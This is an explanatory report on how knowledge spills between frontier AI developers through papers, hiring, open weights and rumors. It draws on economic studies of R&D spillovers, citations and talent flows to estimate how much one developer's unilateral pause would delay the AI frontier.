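# Knowledge spillovers between frontier AI developers and the effect of unilateral restraint

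## What knowledge spillovers are and how they bear on one developer's restraint

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They compete but also learn from one another. Their researchers read rivals' papers, change employers, try out rivals' products and hear what has worked elsewhere. Economists call knowledge that passes between firms in this way, without full payment, a knowledge spillover. The size of these spillovers matters for AI safety policy because it affects how much one developer's restraint would delay more capable AI. A leading developer that stopped training stronger models for six months might delay the most capable AI by six months if its rivals had been relying on its discoveries. The delay could be a few weeks if they were close behind and would have made the same progress anyway.

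By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The article also described a growing consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". Whether that is right depends largely on how much the other labs rely on the one that pauses.

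### What counts as a spillover

The frontier is the capability of the best model any developer has, and a frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or close to it. The public frontier counts only released models, while the internal frontier also counts unreleased ones, and the two can differ widely. In Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, an April 2026 interview, OpenAI's chief executive recalled that the company had finished training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it, and that almost nobody outside the company knew of it in the meantime.

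A knowledge spillover between AI developers is progress that one developer makes because of another's research, without paying the other the full cost of that research. Partial payment is common. For example, a company that buys access to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers has paid to use the model, but hardly for the years of research behind it. Progress made under a full-price license is not a spillover, because the technology's owner sets the terms and can refuse.

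Shared suppliers also cause confusion about spillovers. In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, a survey of the economic literature first published in 1992, Griliches (1998) complained that researchers often confused the benefits of buying improved products with the benefits of borrowing ideas. A firm that buys a much better computer at a price that does not reflect the improvement becomes more productive because of the computer maker's research, but it has not learned any of the maker's ideas. Griliches kept the term "true spillovers" for ideas that one research team borrows from another's results. Makers of photographic equipment and makers of scientific instruments, for instance, may buy little from each other but still learn a good deal from each other because they work on similar things. By that standard, two AI developers that get faster chips from the same manufacturer have received no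 spillover from each other. The same is true of two developers that buy training data from one contractor, unless the contractor's staff carry one client's methods to the other.

Two teams that discover the same technique independently are not an example of a spillover. Outsiders may be unable to tell this from copying, especially when companies publish little. The distinction matters a lot for restraint, because stopping the first team would not have affected the second.

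### How knowledge travels, and what a developer can hold back

Papers and technical reports describe methods publicly. Researchers who change employers bring what they know, including what their old team tried and gave up; *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) treats such moves as a source of productivity gains for the firms that hire them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, let a rival inspect a finished model and build on it. Even when a model's parameters are secret, a rival can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Other teams also learn where to put their effort when they hear that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this effect to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others realize that they can do it too.

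Knowledge flows in both directions. Epoch AI points out that companies with a lot of computing power also copy those with little, particularly when the latter release open models, and that researchers move both ways. A developer that stops training can therefore keep learning from rivals that continue.

Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows, pauses or withholds without any agreement that others will do the same. It may pause training, which means that it stops making more capable models for a time. It may keep its research to itself while development continues. Or it may finish a model and keep the public from using it. In a coordinated pause, by contrast, several developers stop under the same conditions, and Anthropic adds that each must be able to verify that the others really have stopped. What one developer can close off by itself depends on the form of restraint it picks:

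| Channel | Pausing training | Withholding research | Withholding a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Fewer new results; old papers remain | Closed | Open, except for papers about the model |
| Hiring | Open | Open | Open |
| Open weights | No stronger releases; old ones remain | Open | Closed for that model |
| Model outputs | Existing models only | Open | Closed for that model |
| News that something works | Little new to report | Open once a product shows the result | Closed only while the model stays secret |

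Rivals can still hire the developer's researchers during a pause, and they might hire more of them if researchers who want to train larger models leave for companies that still do. Rivals can also keep reading, downloading and querying whatever the developer released before the pause, so the supply of ideas to borrow shrinks gradually.

Withholding a model hinders the developer's own research less than other forms of restraint do. Its staff can still use the model and build on it, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4, so the internal frontier may keep advancing while the public one does not. Developers already routinely withhold some research, for reasons that may have nothing to do with slowing down. Several accounts in *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, indicate that leading companies keep at least some of their safety research internal, though its author was much less confident about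 why.

At the opposite extreme, every company would publish its findings immediately and all would work from one shared frontier. Gan (2026) models this case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and notes that real releases fall well short of it, because they come late and companies keep part of the research private. In practice, most spillover channels are partly open most of the time.

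### Who is delayed, and by how much

One developer's restraint can slow a rival, delay the frontier, and give another developer the lead, but these effects need not occur together. If the developer that stops was only slightly ahead and its rivals needed nothing from it, a rival takes the lead and the frontier is barely delayed.

The dependence share connects knowledge spillovers to the effect of one developer's restraint. It is the fraction of a developer's progress in a period that it would not have made without another developer's new advances. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, and each normally gains 10 points in six months on some scale of capability. If A stops for six months, B has nothing new to learn from A and gains only 7 points. Three of B's usual 10 points depended on A, so the dependence share is 30 percent.

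After those six months, B has made 4.2 months of normal progress, so it is 1.8 months behind schedule but has overtaken A. The frontier is 3.8 months late because A gave up its two-month lead and B lost 1.8 months. The delay would have been only two months if B had not depended on A at all. If B had depended on A entirely, B would have made no progress, A would still be ahead, and the frontier would be six months late.

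Counting borrowed ideas can easily overstate the share. If B took a technique from A but would have found it alone two months later, A contributed only those two months. If a third developer, C, would have published much the same thing as A, B can depend heavily on its rivals as a group but only a little on any one of them. A joint pause by A and C would then slow B far more than a pause by A alone. A short pause at A may also have little effect on B at first, because B may still be working through what A published half a year ago.

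*America First*, a newsletter essay, includes a metric similar to the dependence share in a list of AI metrics that it would be good to have. The metric is the proportion of a release by a non-American lab that is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models". The essay suggests that if this proportion were high, American companies acting together might slow AI nearly as well as a global agreement would, and much sooner. It calls this speculation. The metric also concerns countries, while the dependence share concerns single developers, so a figure for American companies as a group would not reliably indicate what any one of them could achieve.

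### Copying or common causes

The dependence share compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. The leading developers' models do improve at around the same time. One would expect this if the developers copied one another, but just as much if they never did and all bought more computing power each year and read the same university research.

Social scientists who study groups face this difficulty too, and Manski (1993) called it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. A researcher sees that members of a group behave alike and wants to know whether the group influences its members. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski 2006) explains the name with the example of someone who watches a person and a mirror image move together. Without knowing optics, the observer cannot tell whether the image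 drives the person, the person drives the image, or both respond to something else. The observer needs outside knowledge of how mirrors work to settle the question, however long they watch.

For AI the most obvious common cause is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Two developers that raise their compute on the same schedule will tend to improve together even without copying, and a pause by one would then not change the other's pace. The finding supports the common-cause explanation, but only to a limited extent. The data end in March 2025, and a company may well buy more compute because a rival has just shown that a larger model is worthwhile.

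The same researchers also estimated how much techniques common to the whole field had improved. Reaching a given test score took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. They inferred this progress from models' release dates, so the figure combines what developers took from one another with what all of them took from public science, and is not a measure of spillovers.

Altman gave a similarly mixed answer in the Stripe interview when asked why coding models had suddenly become good. OpenAI had also wondered why several companies crossed that threshold around the same time. Altman mentioned stronger reasoning, enough data and feedback from programmers, all of which each company could have arrived at separately. He added that it is much easier to do something "once you know something's possible". He was speaking on stage and did not try to say how much each factor mattered.

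Griliches saw the problem as especially bad within a single industry, where every firm draws on the same pool of knowledge, so researchers cannot measure the pool's contribution by comparing firms. Frontier AI is a single industry with few firms. Timing offers some help, because borrowed ideas take time to understand and use. Griliches therefore distrusted studies in which one part of the economy seemed to benefit from another almost at once, and suspected ordinary business cycles instead. This test is much weaker, however, if AI developers can reproduce a result within weeks or months. A more direct trace would be better evidence, such as a citation, a researcher's change of employer or a rival's phrasing in a model's answers.

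Even when there is a trace, the parties may disagree about what passed between them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce a singularity, a point at which the flow becomes infinitely fast. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced solutions to several closely related problems, found with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started work a week before, after its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's own account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, attributes the effort to both the rumors and a jump in its internal model's performance.

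Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had also adopted the pair's method. Scientific American reported that the methods were similar, but Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied any influence. The similarity could come from earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, on which both teams relied heavily, according to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster and Alpöge had themselves used OpenAI's models, among others. The rumor therefore counts as a spillover by OpenAI's own account, while the method remains in dispute. Without the rumor, OpenAI might have started later or chosen other problems. How much later is unknown, though its agents needed only about 88 hours once they were running.

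## Evidence from research spending and citations

Economists have long measured knowledge spillovers. Some test whether a firm does better when other firms with similar technology spend more on research. Others trace citations from later patents and papers back to earlier ones. Researchers have applied both methods to AI, and the results are better evidence of where ideas came from than of how much later a rival would have had them without the spillover.

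### When other firms spend more on research

One firm's research can both help and hurt another firm, which may learn from it but may also lose customers to the improved product. A simple comparison of a firm's success with related firms' research spending mixes these two effects, which may partly cancel out.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the effects by measuring how close firms are in technology separately from how close they are in the market. In an early draft (2010), they gave the example of IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel, which all patented in similar fields. IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and Intel and Motorola in semiconductors, but the two pairs hardly competed with each other. Extra research at Intel could therefore help IBM without taking many of its customers, while extra research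 at Apple could both help IBM and take its customers.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis on 1,985 American companies with data up to 2015. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each firm, they listed the share of its patents in each of 426 technology classes. Comparing two firms' lists gave a closeness score from 0 (no class in common) to 1 (identical shares). A firm with all its patents in one class would score 0.71 against a firm with half its patents in that class and half in another.
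2. They multiplied every other firm's accumulated research spending by its closeness score and added up the results. The sum is the pool of research from which a firm might learn.
3. They built a second pool in the same way from firms' sales across 473 industries. It measures how much research a firm's market rivals do.
4. They estimated how a firm's market value, relative to its capital, moved with the two pools of the year before:

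ln(value ÷ capital) = f(own research) + b × ln(technology pool) + c × ln(market pool) + controls

The controls include a constant for each firm and one for each year, so the estimate is based on how a firm changes over time compared with other firms. A positive b means firms gain from research by their technological neighbors, and a negative c means they lose from research by competitors.

Productivity offers a check on this interpretation, because a competitor's new product can take a firm's customers but should not make the firm less productive. As expected, Lucking and colleagues found that more research by a firm's market rivals was associated with lower market value but had almost no relation to productivity. More research by its technological neighbors was associated with higher market value and productivity.

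The estimates of market value differ quite a lot between versions:

| Change in market value for 10 percent more research by: | Technologically similar firms | Firms in the same market |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, 2010 draft | +2.4% | −0.7% |
| Bloom and colleagues, published in 2013 | +3.8% | −0.8% |
| Lucking and colleagues | +3.2% | −0.9% |
| Lucking and colleagues, using tax differences | +1.0% | −0.9% |

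Epoch AI drew on this research when it argued that spillovers could not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It cited a paper, without naming it in the text, in which 10 percent more research by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2 to 3 percent higher market value. This is very probably the paper by Bloom and colleagues, because the estimate in their draft was 2.4 percent. Their published estimate is above Epoch AI's range. Lucking and colleagues' estimate for the whole period is also slightly above it, although their estimates for separate five-year periods run from 2.2 to 3.5 percent.

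Epoch AI considered the effect small, but warned that it was not directly comparable with a gap in compute. Whether it is small depends on the comparison. In Lucking and colleagues' data, 10 percent more research by a firm itself, relative to its capital, also went with about 3.2 percent higher market value. But the median firm's technology pool was about 1,300 times as large as the median firm's own accumulated research, so 10 percent of that pool is about 130 times as much research as the median firm had accumulated itself.

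A promising new field can raise every firm's research spending and market value at once. To address this problem, Lucking and colleagues used research tax credits, which vary between American states and over time and change how much a firm's neighbors spend for reasons that have little to do with new technical opportunities. With this adjustment, the estimated effect on market value fell by about two-thirds, but the effect on productivity did not fall. A 10 percent increase in research by technological neighbors was associated with 2.4 percent more output from the same inputs before the adjustment and 2.9 percent more after it. Investors' enthusiasm for a whole field may explain much of the effect on market value, but it less plausibly explains the gain in productivity.

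### From market value to a dependence share

Market value reflects the profits investors expect, so even a perfect estimate of the effect on market value would not be a dependence share. If one AI developer paused, a rival's market value might well rise because the rival stood to win customers, even while its research slowed.

Productivity is a more relevant measure, but it does not settle how much one developer's pause would slow another either, because that also depends on how fast the other was moving. Suppose that developer B draws equally on four rivals, including A, and that each of them normally adds 50 percent to its accumulated research in six months. If A pauses, its past work stays available and the other three carry on. The pool of research B draws on ends up about 8 percent smaller than it would have been. If B's capability responds as output did in Lucking and colleagues' first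 productivity estimate, it ends up about 2 percent lower. That is about 22 percent of B's progress if its capability would normally have improved by 10 percent, but only about 4 percent if it would have doubled.

The estimates are also averages over many industries, most of them in manufacturing. In their draft, Bloom and colleagues looked separately at computer hardware, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications equipment, and found technology spillovers in all three. The effects were larger than in the full sample and varied widely, so an average over all the industries is a poor guide to a handful of AI companies.

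Running the same regression on frontier developers would be difficult. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products built on similar technology, so the research each could learn from would be almost the same as the research that threatens its sales. The method works only if the two differ. Google's market value also depends heavily on advertising, and patents reveal little about a company that keeps its methods secret.

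A pause by one developer might slow its rivals by reducing competitive pressure, as well as by depriving them of knowledge. Lucking and colleagues found that firms spent slightly more on research, relative to their sales, when their market rivals spent more. Their coefficient implies an increase of about 0.5 percent for every 10 percent increase by rivals, although their text misplaces the decimal point and gives 5.4 percent. If AI developers behave similarly, a pause by one would slightly reduce the pressure on the others. The evidence is weak, because Bloom and colleagues could no longer distinguish the effect from zero once they used tax differences in their draft, and it was only marginally significant in the later study.

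Studies that apply these ideas to AI answer somewhat different questions. *AI Spillover is Different* covers more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. It weights other firms' AI investment by the AI workers a company hired from them, rather than by patents. Productivity gains from these spillovers were two to three times as large as those from ordinary information technology, after adjusting for workforce size. The great majority of these companies use AI but do not build frontier models.

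Mertens and colleagues studied language models, but their estimate of shared progress does not separate each company's contribution. They found that technical progress mattered most below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. That figure includes developers' own techniques as well as borrowed ones. Even so, borrowing could account for more of the gains of developers well behind the frontier than of the leaders, whose gains came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute.

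### Following citations

A citation is a more direct trace of an idea that has moved from one organization to another. The standard way of interpreting patent citations comes from a 1993 study by Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson, who tested whether knowledge spreads more easily over short distances. They collected a set of patents and the later patents that cited them. Companies in the same industry tend to cluster, which could by itself explain why many of the citing patents came from the same area as the originals. They therefore matched each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same technological field and about the same time that did not cite the original. The economists treated the fact that citing patents came from the original's area more often than the controls did as evidence of local spillovers.

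A similar study of AI could ask whether Anthropic's papers cite Google's more often than papers by other groups on the same subjects do. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, Epoch AI's study of industry research, had a broader aim and used no such controls. They collected 66,175 publications from leading companies, dating from 2010 to the middle of 2023, and counted the citations that each received in its first few years. Google and Microsoft led in total publications and citations. Relative to the number of authors, DeepMind did better than Microsoft, with 47 citations per author against 26. (DeepMind was still largely separate from Google's other AI teams for most of the period.)

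In the same study, Cottier and colleagues also took techniques from a survey of large language models, searched for the earliest paper on each, and checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models used it. Techniques from Google, not counting DeepMind, appeared most often. They included the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. OpenAI's techniques appeared about a third as often, followed by those of Meta and DeepMind.

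These findings describe the field in mid-2023, when Anthropic was too new to appear in the publication counts. The adoption figures group techniques by the company that introduced them, regardless of who adopted them, so they do not show how much OpenAI took from Google or how often Google reused its own work.

Few of the more recent studies track how ideas move between named developers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind, with an average of 72 citations each. OpenAI had 64 papers averaging 278 citations, and Anthropic had 62 averaging 131. These figures include citations from academics who will never train a frontier model, so they indicate general influence but are weak evidence of influence on rival developers.

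In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) examined who cites whom by source of funding, using nearly 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences up to 2022. Industry-funded papers increasingly cited one another, and did so 2 percent more often than they cited papers with other kinds of funding. Companies may have been learning from one another, or they may have been working on the same subjects. Controls matched by subject, like those in the 1993 patent study, would help distinguish these explanations.

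*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, with each technique's date and origin. Both models used the Transformer, which came from American industry. Llama 3 also used a normalization method that British academics introduced in 2019 and a more efficient form of attention that American industry researchers published in May 2023. A pause at a company would not have stopped the academic contribution.

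*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on named developers, but covers only open-weight models. Türkoğlu examined a widely used software library in which developers and volunteers publish reference code for such models. Across the library, 288 core building blocks came from another model's code. Meta's Llama supplied 80 of them, which 47 other designs used. DeepSeek-V3 supplied 13, one of Alibaba's Qwen models 12, and a model from the French company Mistral 10. Türkoğlu warns that these counts measure code reuse, not influence on design. Around 2024 the library began encouraging contributors to write new models as edits of existing ones, which accounts for part of the apparent borrowing.

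Türkoğlu also read the technical reports and found that the developers whose attributions he checked credited their sources. Alibaba's Qwen3 report, for example, cites the paper behind a small change to the attention mechanism that distinguishes Qwen3's code from Llama's. But a citation does not show how much the borrowed technique helped. Türkoğlu points to an earlier experiment in which Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in a shared codebase and found that most did not improve performance. A developer can therefore adopt and cite a technique without gaining anything from it. In the 40 reports Türkoğlu sampled, only 19 of 73 claims to a new design or training method came with a controlled test of it, so the developers themselves may often not know how much a technique contributed.

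### What citations miss

Many useful ideas pass between companies without leaving a citation. Suppose an engineer at company B hears from a friend at company A that a certain training method fails on large models. Company B drops its plans to try the method and saves two months of work, but no paper records the exchange. Epoch AI counts gossip among researchers as one way smaller developers can pick up a leader's innovations.

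Citation counts also commonly show borrowing where there was none. Authors cite papers to be polite, to show that they know the field or to satisfy a reviewer. Patent examiners add references to work that the inventor may never have read. There is no reason to expect courtesy citations and uncited borrowing to cancel out, and certainly not for every pair of companies.

If A keeps a discovery secret and nobody learns of it, rivals gain nothing, and the absence of citations is accurate. If C later finds the same thing independently and publishes it, B will cite C, which is also accurate, since B would have made the same progress without A. Citations mislead when the secret leaks, because B may then have learned a great deal from A without any public record of it. B may even cite C's later paper for an idea it first heard from one of A's employees.

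Leaks of this sort matter more as companies publish less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen notably by 2024. The paper suggests that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. In Gnewuch and colleagues' data, the share of papers with industry funding fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence of a broad decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

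None of these figures isolates research that makes frontier models more capable. Companies' share of conference papers can fall because academics write more, and Gnewuch and colleagues caution that companies may have moved to their own publication channels. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain. But companies have the strongest commercial reasons to hide the results that would help competitors most, so a moderate fall in the number of papers could come with a much larger fall in useful information.

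For techniques published up to about 2022, citations give a reasonable picture of who supplied the field with ideas. After that, they mostly cover open-weight developers, who still describe their models to some extent. Even among Türkoğlu's 40 reports, only one disclosed the mixture of training data, the amount of data and the compute together. If DeepSeek uses an idea from a published OpenAI paper, its report will probably mention it, but if OpenAI uses an idea from DeepSeek in a secret model, nobody outside may know. Citation counts would then make companies that publish look more dependent on others than companies that do not.

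### What a developer gains by publishing

Publishing helps rivals, but it also brings knowledge back to the firm that publishes. Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge*, review several reasons firms publish. Publications attract good researchers, keep a firm in contact with universities, and can prevent others from patenting an idea. They can also persuade outsiders to work on the firm's approach, and the firm can then use those outsiders' discoveries.

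Jee and Sohn tested this last possibility with AI research from 2006 to 2017. For each paper that a firm published, they tracked the later papers that cited it and when related patents appeared. As the citing papers grew in number and became more similar to the original, both the firm and outsiders were more likely to obtain related patents, and the relationship was significantly stronger for the firm. Related patents were also more common when a larger share of the citing papers came from industry, but here the firm had no clear advantage over outsiders. A developer may therefore gain more than its competitors when academics take up its work, but not when other companies do.

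The result is a correlation. A firm that publishes on a subject is usually still working on it, and might have patented just as much if nobody had read the paper. The data also end well before today's language models and leave out work that companies keep secret. Still, the finding gives some reason to think that a developer that stops publishing may harm itself as well as its rivals.

Reading other people's research is of limited use to a company that does none of its own. Economists call the ability to recognize, understand and apply outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". The term comes from a 1990 paper by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who argued that firms build this ability largely through their own research. An experienced team may guess from a vague remark in a rival's report which experiments to try, while a team that has never trained a large model might struggle even with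 a full description.

Epoch AI gives some evidence that this applies to AI. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the American leaders, use much more of it on experiments than on the final training of their models. They would need far fewer experiments if they could copy finished methods from the frontier. Some of the experiments are presumably for their own inventions, so the figures don't measure how much compute it takes them to absorb a borrowed idea.

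Absorptive capacity makes the dependence share harder to interpret. An advance that requires both A's discovery and B's own experiments counts in full toward B's dependence on A, even though B's research is just as necessary. A dependence share of 40 percent therefore does not mean that B's own work was responsible for only the other 60 percent.

If a developer stops all research on more capable models, its staff may gradually lose the ability to use what rivals discover in the meantime, and it could take longer to catch up afterwards. A developer that stops only its largest training runs and continues small experiments would probably keep more of that ability.

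## Evidence from researchers changing employers

A researcher who moves from one AI developer to another brings knowledge that may never have been published. Some of the borrowing between developers therefore happens through hiring and doesn't appear in citations, and a developer cannot prevent it by publishing less. Public data show roughly how many researchers move between the leading developers, but there is much less evidence on what their new employers learn from them.

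### What a researcher takes along

Some of this knowledge is hard to write down. For example, an engineer who has overseen several large training runs may notice within hours that a new one is going wrong. Researchers also remember what failed, which papers mostly leave out. Experienced people have a better sense of which experiments are worth running. This can save a lot of money because experiments take up most of AI developers' spending on compute, according to Epoch AI.

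The law treats documents and code differently from experience. In the United States, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Source code often qualifies, and a company can sue an employee who copies it for a new employer. Employees are free to use their general skill and experience in a new job. The boundary is not always clear, since a specific unpublished method can be a trade secret even if the employee only remembers it.

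The knowledge a recruit shares with a new employer is usually a spillover, even when the salary is high. Meta reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars or more (Fortune, 2026), but that money went to the researchers, not to the companies that had paid for their earlier work. When a researcher moves from company A to company B, A loses a worker and B gains one, but both companies can keep the knowledge. Hiring figures combine this transfer of labor with the spread of knowledge.

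### Measuring what moves with people

The most common method is to collect online career profiles and count moves between companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) links companies by these moves and tests whether a company's position in the resulting network helps predict its later performance, beyond the number of AI workers it employs. Profiles cover many people, but a job title such as "member of technical staff" reveals little about what someone knows.

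Author lists reveal more about a researcher's subject. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, named 29 authors, 13 of whom had left the company. But people whose work stays secret do not appear on author lists, so this method becomes less useful as companies publish less.

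Neither method shows whether the new employer learned anything. A 2011 study by Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal came closer. They matched patents that inventors had obtained before changing employers with similar control patents, then compared how often the hiring firm cited each before and after the move. Hiring an inventor increased the firm's citations of that inventor's earlier patents by about 219 percent, although from a low base. Firms tend to hire inventors whose work already interests them, so counting only citations after the move would overstate the effect of hiring.

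Almost half of the increase came from the recruits continuing to build on their own inventions. Their share stayed high for a surprisingly long time, which suggests that their knowledge spread slowly to new colleagues. If AI developers are similar, a company that hires a rival's researcher may lose much of the benefit when that researcher leaves.

*AI Spillover is Different* found large productivity gains from hiring other firms' AI workers, but it did not account for other channels, such as partnerships between companies or shared technology platforms. Companies that exchange staff may well have these links too, in which case some of the gains attributed to hiring came from them.

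### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining or starting a competing business for some time after leaving. Economists study changes in non-compete law because they make moving easier or harder for reasons unrelated to any one company's success. In Michigan, non-competes were unenforceable until 1985, when an antitrust reform repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared Michigan's inventors with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes, and found that those in Michigan became less likely to change employers. The effect was stronger for people with skills specific to their firm and for specialists in narrow fields, which probably describes many of those who train frontier models. The study measured moves but did not measure what employers learned from them.

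California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have their headquarters, voids nearly all non-competes for employees. The rule dates from the state's 1872 Civil Code, which invalidated contracts that stop someone from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2008 the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions, because the legislature had chosen to protect employees' freedom to change jobs. Law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California got the rule largely by historical accident, and that the resulting movement of engineers between companies helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston.

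DeepMind is headquartered in London, and English courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used non-competes to keep some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. Researchers still remember some of what they learned after a year, but details of the latest training methods may be out of date by then.

### Who hires from whom

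The investment firm SignalFire (2025) and Zeki Data have published the most widely quoted figures on the leading developers. SignalFire's retention rates are the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. OODA Loop gives SignalFire's figures for engineers hired per departure, and Nolan gives Zeki's figures for research and advanced engineering staff.

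| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 64% | 78% (DeepMind) |
| Hires per departure, mid-2025 (SignalFire) | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Hires per departure, 2025 unless stated (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 | 3 | about 2 (DeepMind, third quarter of 2026) |

The sources agree that Anthropic had the highest ratio of staff gained to staff lost, but their figures for that ratio differ widely, at 2.7 and 22. Zeki counts a narrower group of jobs, which may explain part of the difference. The retention rates are also old, because they cover people hired when Anthropic was still a small company, before the bidding war of 2025.

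Most published figures on the direction of moves also favor Anthropic. SignalFire reported eight moves from OpenAI to Anthropic for every move in the opposite direction, and almost 11 from DeepMind to Anthropic for every move back. In Zeki's data for the year to August 2026, 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

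Zeki reported that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language and multimodal models, because 19.2 percent of the people who left specialized in them but only 15.6 percent of those who joined did. These percentages alone don't establish a net loss, which also depends on how many people left and joined. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, so their number grew even if their share of the staff fell.

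The evidence on xAI and on Chinese developers is thinner. According to xAI's lawsuit, eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time, but the published retention comparisons omit xAI. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Some people do move from American to Chinese companies. Yonghui Wu, for example, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead AI research after many years at Google.

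Researchers may also join a company because it is already doing well. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that one attraction of OpenAI and Anthropic was the chance to get shares before the companies went public. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that researchers care about access to computing power. A company with good models, a rising valuation and plenty of chips will attract people from its rivals and will probably also keep improving. A simple correlation between hiring and later progress would exaggerate how much the recruits contributed.

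Net flows are also a poor measure of spillovers. If 50 researchers moved from A to B and 50 from B to A, the net flow would be zero, but each company would have 50 people who knew how the other worked. Some researchers even return to a former employer. Lilian Weng, who had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab, left the startup in the summer of 2026 and was reportedly going back to OpenAI.

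### Meta's hiring drive

Meta's hiring in 2025 is the nearest thing to an experiment. In April it released Llama 4, which was well behind the best models, and within months it was hiring researchers from the companies ahead of it. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) lists seven announced recruits from OpenAI, two from DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the startup Sesame. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* describes an unconfirmed leak that put the team at 44 people, 40 percent of them from OpenAI. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) reports that Shengjia Zhao, one of the OpenAI recruits, became the group's chief scientist.

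The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. In *Muse Spark* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 52 points on an index that combines several benchmarks, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. This comparison overstates the gain, because Muse Spark is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and Llama 4 Maverick is not. Several developers had published methods for training reasoning models before Meta began hiring.

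Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. The company had spent nine months rebuilding its methods for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It trained a series of small models with the new methods and estimated from them that reaching a given level of performance would take less than a tenth of the compute Llama 4 Maverick had needed.

Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the recruits. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared technical progress was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. If that pace continued, a company that kept up with the field would have needed about a third as much compute by the time Muse Spark appeared. The recruits' knowledge and other causes would then account for the remaining improvement, which is at least threefold. The calculation is rough, because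 the two estimates measure efficiency differently and Llama 4 Maverick may have been unusually inefficient for its time.

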